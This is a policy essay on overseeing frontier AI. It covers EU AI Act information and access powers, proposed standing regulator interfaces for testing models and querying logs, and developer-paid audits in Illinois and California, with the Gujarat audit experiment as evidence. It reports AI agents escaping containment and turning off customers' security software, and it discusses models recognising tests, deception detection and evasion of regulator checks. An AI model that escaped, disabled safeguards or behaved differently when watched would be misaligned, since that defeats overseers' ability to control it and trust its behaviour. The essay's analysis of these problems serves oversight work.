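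Experts must also protect what they learn, and the Commission has to assess their security arrangements before it appoints them. The events of 2026 suggest that this check is worthwhile, because an outside tester with an employee's level of access could cause the kind of incident it was supposed to investigate. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* attributes the escapes of Anthropic's Claude models to a configuration error at Irregular, which was testing them for Anthropic. Commissioner Virkkunen told the scientific panel in October of loss-of-control incidents at independent evaluators as well as at developers, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

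Because a dangerous model could remain on sale while the experts work, Article 5 of the regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also have prima facie evidence that the developer has broken the Act, meaning enough evidence to establish a violation unless the developer can rebut it.

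Danger alone therefore isn't enough for an interim order. If a model proved dangerous even though its developer had followed every rule, the Commission would have to use Article 93 instead. Article 5 also confirms that the Commission can request information and evaluate models before opening proceedings, so a developer can't refuse access on the grounds that it faces no formal case.

### Access by agreement

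In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI models for the federal government under voluntary agreements with developers. Hatheway reports that in May 2026 CAISI announced expanded testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI focuses on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

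Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests models with developers' cooperation. In May it was the only institution that had been able to test Anthropic's Mythos model directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic had otherwise limited access to selected technology partners and cybersecurity companies.

That same month, OpenAI offered to let the Commission see a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission welcomed the offer but hadn't decided whether the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA or its own digital department would use the access. Spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists only that the Commission would take the necessary precautions when asked how it would keep such access secure.

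Talks with Anthropic were slower. CNA's *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* reports that the Commission had met the company four or five times without discussing access to its models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos. The Commission's knowledge of the two models therefore depended on what each company was willing to offer and when.

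Voluntary access still has advantages. The British institute was testing Mythos while the EU, despite having a detailed law, was still holding meetings. Voluntary agreements can also cover models before release, whereas lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to models that are still being tested. A company may also speak more openly to a partner that can't fine it.

Hatheway is sceptical of this approach. CAISI describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, which is an awkward role for an independent evaluator. Hatheway also criticises a White House proposal for officials to examine models before release, arguing that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight.

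A regulator is in a weak position if a developer can withdraw its access. The developer is most likely to do so after an accident or a critical finding, when the regulator most needs to look. The regulator may also be unable to repeat a test after an update, so it can't tell whether a repair worked. Even if the developer never withdraws access, the possibility may discourage the regulator from asking unwelcome questions or publishing unflattering results.

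A developer may not be free to decide who gets access to its models. *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (The Star, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut access to two powerful models in June 2026 to comply with a US national security order. Virkkunen, the EU tech chief, responded that Europe was a trusted partner and that governments needed to cooperate on powerful models.

A legal right to access would help a regulator deal with a reluctant company, but it might not overcome an order from another government. If the US government forbade Anthropic to show a model to foreign officials and the European Commission demanded to see it, the company would have to disobey one of them. The Commission could fine the company or exclude the model from the EU market, but it couldn't force its way into a data centre in the United States.

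### How the Commission has used its powers

Virkkunen said before the summer that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August, according to Agence Europe. Since then, the Commission has asked many questions.

- **24 August 2026:** Three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, the AI Office sends its first formal requests for information, Mätzler reports.
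- **26 August:** A spokesman has confirmed that requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.
- **9 October:** The German news agency dpa reports that Virkkunen has named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said that several Chinese companies also received requests (dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)).
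- **6 November:** The AI Office sends OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the summer's incidents.
- **24 November:** Their replies arrive, according to KultureGeek, a French technology site.
- **4 December:** Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings against both companies could begin that month or in January.

Some of the August requests were about copyright and the data companies had used to train their models, and others were about safety. According to ECO, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that in the safety requests the Commission had asked the largest companies what safeguards they had, how they had used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored those models after release. In early November the AI Office was still analysing the companies' replies.

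Sources disagree about when the first requests went out. Mondaq, a site that publishes articles by law firms, gives the date as 29 August, but Borak reported the spokesman's confirmation three days earlier. Mondaq's date is probably that of Virkkunen's announcement, since it was a Saturday and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* reports that she posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend. Mätzler, who represents developers that have to deal with the AI Office, gives 24 August, which fits the other reports.

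Sources also disagree about when the later questions were sent. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who say the Commission approached both companies in October about the incidents. Virkkunen, who is the better source, said on 9 November that the specific questions had gone out the previous Friday, 6 November.

Some of the October coverage probably described the August requests, because Virkkunen had only just named the two companies. KultureGeek reports two requests to each company, which would fit August and November. The Commission may still have sent another letter in between.

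Lawyers also disagree about whether the companies had to answer the August requests. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". In some areas of EU law, companies may ignore a simple request but must answer one that the Commission makes by formal decision. In October, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that the Commission makes this distinction and that outsiders did not know which form the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic had taken. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, and dpa describes those sent to the Chinese companies the same way.

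The text of the Act suggests that the letters were binding. Mondaq explains that the distinction between simple requests and formal decisions comes from Article 75, which covers certain finished AI systems. Article 91, which covers general-purpose models, allows only one kind of request, and the developer must answer it. If the AI Office sent the letters under Article 91, the word "simple" in the title wouldn't make them optional. A company that wanted to ignore one might still argue that the title had misled it.

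The practical difference may be small, because an incomplete answer can justify an evaluation under Article 92. A developer that withheld its monitoring records could face a demand for access to the model.

The Commission doesn't appear to have made any such demand. In December, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. That seems to rule out an access decision against either company by then, and there is no public sign of one against any other developer. Nobody has yet tested the rules on weights, employee-level access or logging in a real case.

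The AI Office has limited capacity for this work. It has 140 staff according to Agence Europe, or about 125 according to other reports, and only 40 of them work on AI safety. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030.

The EU's earlier Digital Services Act offers a rough comparison. Its rules for very large online platforms took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months. Cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January would be about as quick. But Christoph points out that the officials enforcing the earlier law could draw on a larger staff and years of experience with competition cases.

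Opening proceedings wouldn't automatically give the Commission access to a model, because access requires a separate decision under Article 92. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission might be able to prove that from documents alone, but it would probably have to test the models to find out whether they would break out again.

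## What would permanent regulator access look like?

Under the AI Act, the European Commission needs a new decision each time it wants access to a model, and it can use that access for only one evaluation. With permanent access, also called standing access, a regulator could query a model or its records at any time. Lawmakers would decide once who may make which queries, and developers would keep the connection running.

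As of December 2026, no frontier developer was publicly known to have given a regulator such a connection. British and American government testers depend on voluntary agreements, and the Commission is still building its own test environments. Any regulator can open an ordinary customer account, but the developer can read the regulator's questions, filter the answers and close the account.

### Testing the model and searching its records

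A regulator could have a permanent interface for testing the live model, an interface for searching records of its use, or both.

| | Testing interface | Records interface |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator sends | Prompts or whole tasks | A question about past use or incidents |
| What it gets back | The model's responses, perhaps with data on its internal calculations | Usually a count or a rate |
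| What it can learn | What the model can do, including in situations that rarely arise | How often something happens to real users, and where |
| Main weakness | Tests may be unrealistic, and the model may recognise them | It covers only what the developer records and keeps |
| Main danger | Someone could use it to copy the model or find ways around its safeguards | It could expose users' conversations |

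For example, the AI Office could use a testing interface to give the live coding agent 10,000 artificial jobs and see how often it turned off security software. It could use a records interface to find out how often this had happened to real customers.

How much of a model's internals a testing interface should expose depends on the question being investigated. Outside evaluators can often only send prompts and read the outputs, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much this limit matters by varying how much of a model's internal calculations an auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make and how large a detection program the auditor could train.

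In a test on small classifiers, an auditor measuring how differently a model treated two groups of people gained far more from extra queries than from internal access. Such a difference shows up in the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs to measure it.

Internal access mattered most for detecting lies by four large language models. Goyal and colleagues scored the detectors on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The detectors averaged 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no view of the model's internal layers. With a view of one layer, they scored 0.92 with only 100 conversations and 0.98 with 3,000. But even with full access, they averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on.

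A regulator with deep access could therefore still miss a new kind of deception. A simple interface that allows many queries may be enough to answer questions about visible behaviour.

### One query from start to finish

Suppose the coding agent's developer says that a September update fixed the fault. In December, the AI Office wants to check this claim through a records interface. The table shows each step of the query, with invented figures.

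| Step | Who builds it | Who could distort the result | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official asks in what share of EU coding sessions last week the agent turned off security software | The regulator writes the query; the developer documents its logs | The regulator, through vague wording; the developer, by reading "turned off" narrowly | Shared definitions, with example sessions that must count |
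| A second official approves the query, and the developer's system confirms that the law permits it | The regulator runs the approvals; the developer builds the automatic gate | An official who misuses the system; a developer that stalls | Outside review of approvals; a deadline and written reasons for any refusal |
| A program searches the logs on the developer's servers | The developer | The developer, by leaving out logs or using a weak detector | Comparison with billing records; test sessions planted by the regulator |
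| The system adds up the results and protects users' privacy | The developer, to a public standard | The developer, by using privacy as an excuse to withhold a count | Inspection of the code; fixed rules for withholding |
| The developer signs and returns the figure: 600 of 4 million sessions | The developer | The developer, before signing | Repeated queries; spot checks of raw records |
| Each side logs the query and the result | Each side builds its own log | Either side, by changing an entry | The two sides exchange a code computed from each entry, which would reveal a later change |

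The returned rate is 15 per 100,000 sessions. The AI Office needs to know whether this figure is correct before it can interpret it.

### Checking the figure

The developer can search only the logs it still has. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon dated May 2026. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to keep none of their content. Google's standard period is 90 days. With a 30-day limit, the AI Office couldn't check in December how common the fault had been before the September update.

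With permanent access, the AI Office could run the same query every week and keep only the count. It would then have a figure from before the update without anyone storing the conversations, which is an advantage over requesting data afterwards.

Billing records can help reveal missing logs. Ansari found that all four companies count the tokens (pieces of words) that each request uses. If the billing system shows a quarter more traffic than the query covered, the AI Office knows to ask about the rest. The developer would have to falsify its accounts as well as its logs to hide the gap.

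A harder problem is that the developer's detector may miss some cases. Suppose it found 600 sessions and missed another 600. An official who read 1,000 random unflagged sessions would have about a 14% chance of seeing at least one missed case. For a 95% chance, the official would need to read about 20,000, most of them innocent users' private work.

Planted sessions would work better for rare faults. The regulator could open ordinary customer accounts, provoke the fault 100 times and wait for the developer to report its count. The regulator would then reveal which accounts were its own and ask which of those sessions the detector had caught. If the detector had caught 50 and the developer had reported 600 faults, the true total would probably be closer to 1,200. The test works only if the developer can't recognise the accounts beforehand and the planted sessions resemble real ones.

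Privacy protection makes the figure slightly less exact. One method, differential privacy, adds a random amount to each count so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. Formally, adding or removing one person may change the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. If each person can add at most one to the count and ε is 0.1, the standard method adds an error of about 14 either way. An error of that size hardly matters for a count of 600 but makes a count of 5 useless.

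If the system added a new random error to each answer, an official could ask the same question hundreds of times and average the answers to recover the exact count. To prevent this, the system could store its first answer and return it whenever the question is repeated. The AI Office could then check for consistency by asking for each member state's count and seeing whether the 27 answers roughly add up to the EU total.

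A signature shows who sent the figure and that nobody has changed it since, but the developer can still sign a false figure. Anthropic and Google already sign parts of their models' reasoning so that their own systems can detect later changes. Ansari notes that these signatures don't let outsiders verify where the content came from.

A regulator using a testing interface also needs to know that it is testing the same model that customers use. The most direct check is to run the model in a sealed area of a chip that produces a cryptographic statement of what software is running there. Ansari estimates that regulators could have this check in two to three years. The chips exist, but none of the four companies offers the check through its model API. Another method would prove mathematically that a given model produced a given answer, but it is still far too slow and expensive for frontier models.

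Until such checks are available, the regulator could send the same tests through ordinary customer accounts and compare the results. The interface's answers alone may not be enough. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers and sometimes replaced a classifier's response with its response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. A detector given only the final answers did no better than chance, however much data or computing power it had. It improved when it was also given the classifier's internal calculations. The classifiers were tiny, with five inputs each, so the result is only suggestive for frontier models.

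### How the FDA queries data it doesn't hold

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already checks the safety of medicines by querying data held by other organisations. In 2007 Congress told the agency to build a monitoring system covering 100 million patients by 2012. A pilot began in 2009, and the full system, called Sentinel, started in 2016.

Health insurers and healthcare providers keep their own records and convert them to a common format. An operations centre sends each organisation the same program to run on its own computers. The organisations review the output and return mostly aggregated results. Identifiable records normally stay with the organisation that holds them.

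The case of dabigatran, a blood thinner, shows how useful this can be. After its launch in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding, but it couldn't tell from the reports how many patients had taken the drug safely. The pilot compared new users of dabigatran with new users of warfarin, an older drug, and in 2012 the FDA announced that bleeding didn't appear to be more common with dabigatran. Doctors may have been more likely to report problems with a new drug.

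That answer was incomplete, because the analysis didn't fully adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. In 2014 the FDA published a study of more than 134,000 older patients that did more to adjust for them. It found fewer strokes and brain bleeds with dabigatran but more major bleeding in the stomach and gut. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it compared two coding agents without noticing that one got harder jobs.

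The pilot also helped confirm a rare side effect of a rotavirus vaccine, a bowel obstruction that affected roughly 1 to 1.5 extra infants per 100,000 after the first dose. The researchers checked medical records to confirm the cases, and the FDA revised the vaccine's label in 2013.

The FDA may order a drug company to run a new safety study only if it finds that existing reports and Sentinel aren't enough to answer the question. A similar rule for AI would spare developers some demands for information that the regulator could look up itself.

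But Sentinel's data mostly come from organisations that don't make the drugs and so have little reason to hide a side effect. An AI developer would be answering questions about its own product. Cloud companies that host models are the nearest equivalent to the insurers, though Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic.

### What happened when platforms had to open their data

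Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets regulators demand data held by very large online platforms and search engines to check whether these companies comply with the Act. Regulators can also require them to explain how their algorithms work. Regulators must give reasons for each request, so this is closer to on-demand than permanent access.

Researchers studying systemic risks in the EU can apply through a national regulator for a platform's non-public data. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change to the request, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. It must then propose another way to meet the request, so it can't refuse simply because the data are sensitive.

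Article 40 also gives qualifying researchers continuing access to data that are public on a platform, in real time where technically possible. This provision is the closest to permanent access, and it has led to some of the clearest disputes. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome. That December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

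The Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, but the detailed rules for requesting non-public data took effect only in October 2025. An AI law that promised permanent access without specifying the interface could lead to a similar delay.

The Commission has also sought direct access for itself. In January 2025, it separately used its investigative powers to ask X for access to some of its commercial APIs, so that officials could examine how the company moderated content and how widely accounts' posts spread. The request shows that a regulator can sometimes use an interface a company has already built for its customers.

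### How much should the regulator see?

Proposals for permanent monitoring predate ChatGPT. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) proposed that governments invest in systems for measuring AI research, deployment and effects, and contract out some of the work. Other researchers have since suggested approaches ranging from regular statistics to close supervision of each company.

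Stein and colleagues proposed specific figures that governments could request, including usage by industry, region and purpose. Another is how many minutes a month a model is unavailable, which would matter if hospitals or banks came to depend on it. They note that Britain's financial regulator already monitors interruptions at payment companies. They suggest starting with a few figures, checking whether these are useful and then deciding what to request next. They also point to a 2017 British law that lets the national statistics office require businesses to answer surveys. Voluntary reporting could bias the data, because companies on good terms with the government may provide more than others.

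A model registry would show much less of what happens in use. The one McKernon and colleagues propose would collect only a summary of each developer's post-deployment monitoring techniques. A developer might report that it scans its logs for cyberattacks, but not how many it found. The registry would still be a useful foundation, because a regulator needs to know which models exist and who is responsible for each before it can query them. McKernon and colleagues would also require businesses to check that a model is registered before they use it, which would give developers a commercial reason to register.

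Bank-style supervision would go furthest. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, Wills describes supervision that combines broad access to information with discretion to act on it. Supervisors could read internal documents, interview staff at any level and observe meetings. Depending on what they found, they could give informal advice, require changes, delay a release or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Companies would have to accept supervision before doing certain things, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power.

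This approach could catch problems that a records interface would miss. If a developer's staff decide to stop logging a certain kind of error, every later query for it will return zero, even if the errors continue, but a supervisor who attends the meeting where they decide this can ask why. Wills argues that discretion suits a field that changes quickly, since officials can learn before lawmakers set detailed rules.

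Discretion also has drawbacks. Wills warns that supervisors may become too deferential to the industry, especially when companies offer much higher salaries, or may treat companies arbitrarily. Companies may also find it hard to know how to comply. A fixed set of queries is more predictable and gives officials fewer opportunities for favouritism, but companies can prepare for it more easily.

Whatever the regulator asks for, the answers will be easier to compare if every developer uses the same format. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado et al., 2026) adapts OSCAL, a format that US cloud companies use to document their security controls. A file in this format can state a rule, the threshold for passing and the risk the rule addresses. Software then runs the test and records the result.

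In a trial on credit-scoring data, the software checked whether younger and older applicants had similar chances. The ratio between the two groups' chances was 0.286, below the required 0.50, so the software recorded a failure and opened a task to fix it. It could also have stopped the training automatically.

This system is some way from being a live interface for frontier models. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tested it on credit scoring and medical imaging but did not cover monitoring after release, although the format has fields for it. The lead author works for the company that makes the software. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) warns that automated checks can pass a system that breaks the rules if the checks lack relevant information. A regulator could receive a correctly formatted file every day and still not know about tests the developer left out.

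### Objections and replies

Critics could argue that permanent access would let governments watch what people tell their chatbots. A records interface that returns only counts avoids much of this danger, because officials receive no conversations. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a tool that uses its Claude models to summarise and group conversations and leaves out groups with too few users. A regulator could receive results from a similar tool.

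Counts can still be sensitive. A government might want to know how many people in one town had asked about abortion or how to organise a protest. The law would need to list the permitted purposes, just as the Digital Services Act lets regulators use platform data only to check compliance. An independent body could also review the log of regulators' queries. A later government might weaken these protections, which is a good reason to leave the raw conversations with the developers and let them delete old ones.

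The danger of theft is greater for the testing interface. For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts about the risks of giving outside evaluators access. Even someone who can only send questions may copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Other risks include stolen login details and access that remains open after a project ends. In 2025, for example, thieves stole digital access keys from the chatbot company Salesloft and used them to take large amounts of data from its customers' Salesforce accounts.

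Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, studied evaluators rather than regulators. But a regulator could face the same attacks, and Wills also lists hacking as a risk of supervision. A regulator connected to every leading developer would be an especially attractive target.

Permanent access is compatible with the time limits on access that Hurel and colleagues recommend if the regulator's legal right is permanent but each login expires after, say, an hour. The developer could also limit the number of queries and keep the weights on its own servers. A records interface doesn't need the weights. On-demand access may be better for deep tests of the model's internal calculations, which carry more risk.

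Cost is a weaker objection to the basic interface than to full supervision. Developers already measure usage for billing, though they would still need to build reliable detectors for many kinds of harm. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues cite an estimate that automated compliance tools have cut costs by 40–70%, but a new query system would initially add costs.

Close supervision needs many more staff. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Supervising three AI developers this way would take at least 45 people, more than the 40 AI Office staff who work on safety. Financial regulators often charge the companies they supervise, and an AI regulator could do the same.

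Developers might also tune their models to do well on the regulator's interface. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The regulator could respond by changing its tests often and sending some of them through ordinary accounts. If the coding agent behaved well on the official interface but turned off security software when tested through ordinary accounts, the difference would be evidence of such tuning.

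Tuning can affect the records interface too. A developer might train its agent to leave the security software on but set the software to ignore every file. The weekly count would fall to zero while customers remained unprotected. Fixed definitions make figures comparable over time but also make this kind of evasion easier. The regulator would need to keep some long-running questions and add new ones that the developer couldn't predict.

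Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are the hardest case for a records interface. Cloud companies could answer queries about the copies they host, but nobody could do so for all the copies that people run privately. Ansari adds that users can retrain a model to remove its built-in safeguards, so even good evidence about the original may not apply to a modified copy.

Testing an open-weight model is easier because the regulator can download and examine the weights without anyone's permission. But the regulator would have to rely on surveys, complaints and investigations of harm to learn how people use private copies.

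## Can audits that developers pay for be relied on?

A regulator with too few staff to check developers can use private auditors instead. Illinois will require large developers to have an outside audit every year from 2028, and California has passed two laws about such auditors. All three laws allow the developer to choose and pay its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the developer happy. An experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that this arrangement makes audits much less reliable, and that a government can largely fix the problem.

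### Three things people call an audit

Suppose the developer of the coding agent claims that its monitoring software catches 95% of cases where the agent turns off a customer's security software. People use the word "audit" for a check of this claim by the developer's own staff, by an outside firm the developer hires, or by an outside firm a public body sends.

| | Internal audit | Audit the developer commissions | Audit by a publicly assigned auditor |
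|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The developer's managers or board | The developer | A public body, perhaps by lottery |
| Who pays | The developer | The developer | Developers, through a fee or levy, or taxpayers |
| Who sets the criteria | The developer | The law, a standards body, the auditor or the developer | Usually the law or the public body |
| Who receives the report | The managers or board | The developer, which may have to pass it on | The public body and the developer |

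An internal team knows the developer's systems and can start immediately, but its managers can shelve the report. An outside firm has its own reputation to protect, but it may still want to please the developer to win next year's contract, even if it owns no shares in the developer and its fee doesn't depend on its findings.

Developers can pay for audits without choosing the auditors. If a developer pays into a fund and has no say in who gets the work, the auditor has much less reason to please the developer.

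### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The final text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies the audit rule to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

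The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier-model safety. The Act doesn't specify whether selling consulting services to the developer counts as a forbidden interest, and it doesn't limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor.

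Auditors get access to everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. But the developer can require them to read the material on its premises and can forbid notes and copies. Those limits protect secrets but make it harder for anyone to check the auditor's work later.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may still black out trade secrets and security details, so the state may never see the most important passage.

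The audit covers the part of the Act on safety frameworks and transparency. Since each developer writes its own framework, the auditor largely checks whether the developer keeps its own promises. If the framework says that staff review agent logs once a month, the auditor can find out whether they do, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether once a month is enough. The auditor must also consider the more demanding question of whether the developer has made materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

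The required audit does not cover the duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, which is in a different part of the Act. An auditor would have to check whether the developer followed its own procedure for identifying incidents, but not whether it reported them to the state on time.

A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company covered. An honest audit could give the attorney general the evidence for such a fine, so a developer that has broken its framework has a reason to look for a lenient auditor.

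### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets California's Government Operations Agency designate some auditors as "independent verification organisations". According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028 and must also develop procedures for suspending a designation. AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors, and from 1 January 2029 only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls that an AI developer needs in order to comply with state law.

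Neither law requires developers to buy an audit. SB 813 explicitly rules out such a requirement, and the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No |
| What must the auditor have? | Demonstrated competence | Designation by the state | Registration with the state |
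| What may the auditor earn? | A fee that doesn't depend on the result | A market-rate fee that doesn't depend on the result | "Reasonable compensation" |
| What are the criteria? | The Act and the developer's own framework | Methods that the auditor proposes when it applies | Widely recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist |
| Who gets what? | The developer gets the full report; the state and public get a redacted one | The state gets a yearly report on the auditor's methods and funding | The client gets the audit report |

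By law, Illinois requires audits but doesn't license the auditors, while California vets auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them. A firm that California removed from its register could still look for work in Illinois.

AB 1405 has the more detailed rules on independence. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from evaluating systems they helped to build. An audit firm can't assign anyone who had a relevant job at the developer in the previous 12 months, and nobody working on an audit may discuss a job with the developer during it. Auditors can take a job with the developer as soon as the audit ends, whereas an earlier draft would have made them wait 12 months.

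Another useful rule makes auditors describe the limits of their work, including any important gaps in evidence or access. If a developer refused to show an auditor its coding agent's logs, the auditor would have to mention that in the report. But the report goes to the developer, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

Getting onto the register is fairly easy. An auditor supplies contact details, a description of up to 500 words, any certifications and an account of its procedures. Licensed accountants can mostly follow their profession's rules on independence and reporting instead. The state's website must make clear that registration isn't an endorsement. The register may be most useful for its complaints system, which lets the state investigate reports of misconduct and remove an auditor. The agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5–10 million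 a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

### What California's experts recommended

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered the agency to speed them up and to convene a group of experts. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that he wanted the group to consider having verification organisations check the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already file, and placing such an organisation permanently inside each developer.

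The group reported on 18 November. Its four members were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and three professors, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. They recommended that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards. They also wanted independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These changes would fill the largest gaps in the September laws, which don't set a standard or require testing.

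CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts want the state to license auditors and to revoke the licence of any that lose their independence or lack the technical skill. They suggest more cautiously that California "consider" having officials assign the auditors, which leaves open who would choose them.

The experts would also add a surcharge to the fees that AI companies pay auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing service, so it wouldn't make the auditors less dependent on their clients. A surcharge that rises with the fee would add more to the price of a thorough audit than to that of a quick one. A levy based on a developer's revenue would avoid that difference.

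None of this is law yet. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that California's legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December, and that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required heavily polluting factories to have yearly environmental audits since the 1990s. The factories hired their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that tested a different arrangement. The experiment randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to the new system and left the rest under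 the old one.

At the 233 factories, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned the auditors at random.
- They paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- They sent other technicians back to repeat a random 20% of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

Even if only 20% of readings are re-checked at random, an auditor who invented ten would have about an 11% chance that none of the ten was checked.

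Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied.

Some auditors worked at both groups of factories at the same time. They reported more truthfully at those in the new system, so the difference can't simply come from hiring better or more honest auditors.

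Emissions from the factories in the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others (a standard deviation measures how widely the factories' emissions vary). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk from an honest report because the regulator could shut a factory down or cut off its electricity. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment for its audits.

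The experiment can't show how much each change mattered, because the same factories got nearly all of them together. Random assignment might have achieved little without the re-checks, or the re-checks alone might have produced most of the effect. A government that copied only the central fund might therefore not get the same results.

### What carries over to AI

Auditors paid by AI developers have much the same incentive to please their clients as auditors paid by factories did. A factory didn't have to tie the fee to a good result, because it could hire someone else the next year, and a developer can do the same. Illinois's rules on competence, financial interests and fees address real problems, but they don't remove this incentive.

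Re-checks also suit many claims about a deployed model, because these claims concern narrow facts on which two competent people should agree. If an auditor reports that a developer's staff reviewed the agent logs every month, someone else can look at the same records. A second auditor could also confirm which version of a model was in service on a given day, or recount the incidents in a randomly chosen week.

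Measuring a model's behaviour is harder than measuring particulates in the air. Gujarat had a legal limit for particulates, in milligrams per cubic metre, and a standard way to sample them. No such limit exists for how often a coding agent may turn off security software, and auditors may not agree on what counts as turning it off. How often an agent does this also depends on its instructions and tools.

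Chance adds to the difficulty when a fault is rare. Suppose the agent turns off the software in 15 of every 100,000 sessions. Two honest auditors who each ran 100,000 test sessions could easily find 11 and 19 cases, so a gap of that size wouldn't prove that either had cheated. An auditor of AI models who skewed a result would also have a better excuse than one in Gujarat, so a regulator would need to set the definitions and the number of tests beforehand.

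Random assignment needs a good supply of auditors. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many firms that could measure smoke, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and few qualified testers are free of ties to them. If five auditors are qualified and three have recent ties to a developer, choosing randomly between the other two gives little protection, especially since both may expect to deal with that developer again.

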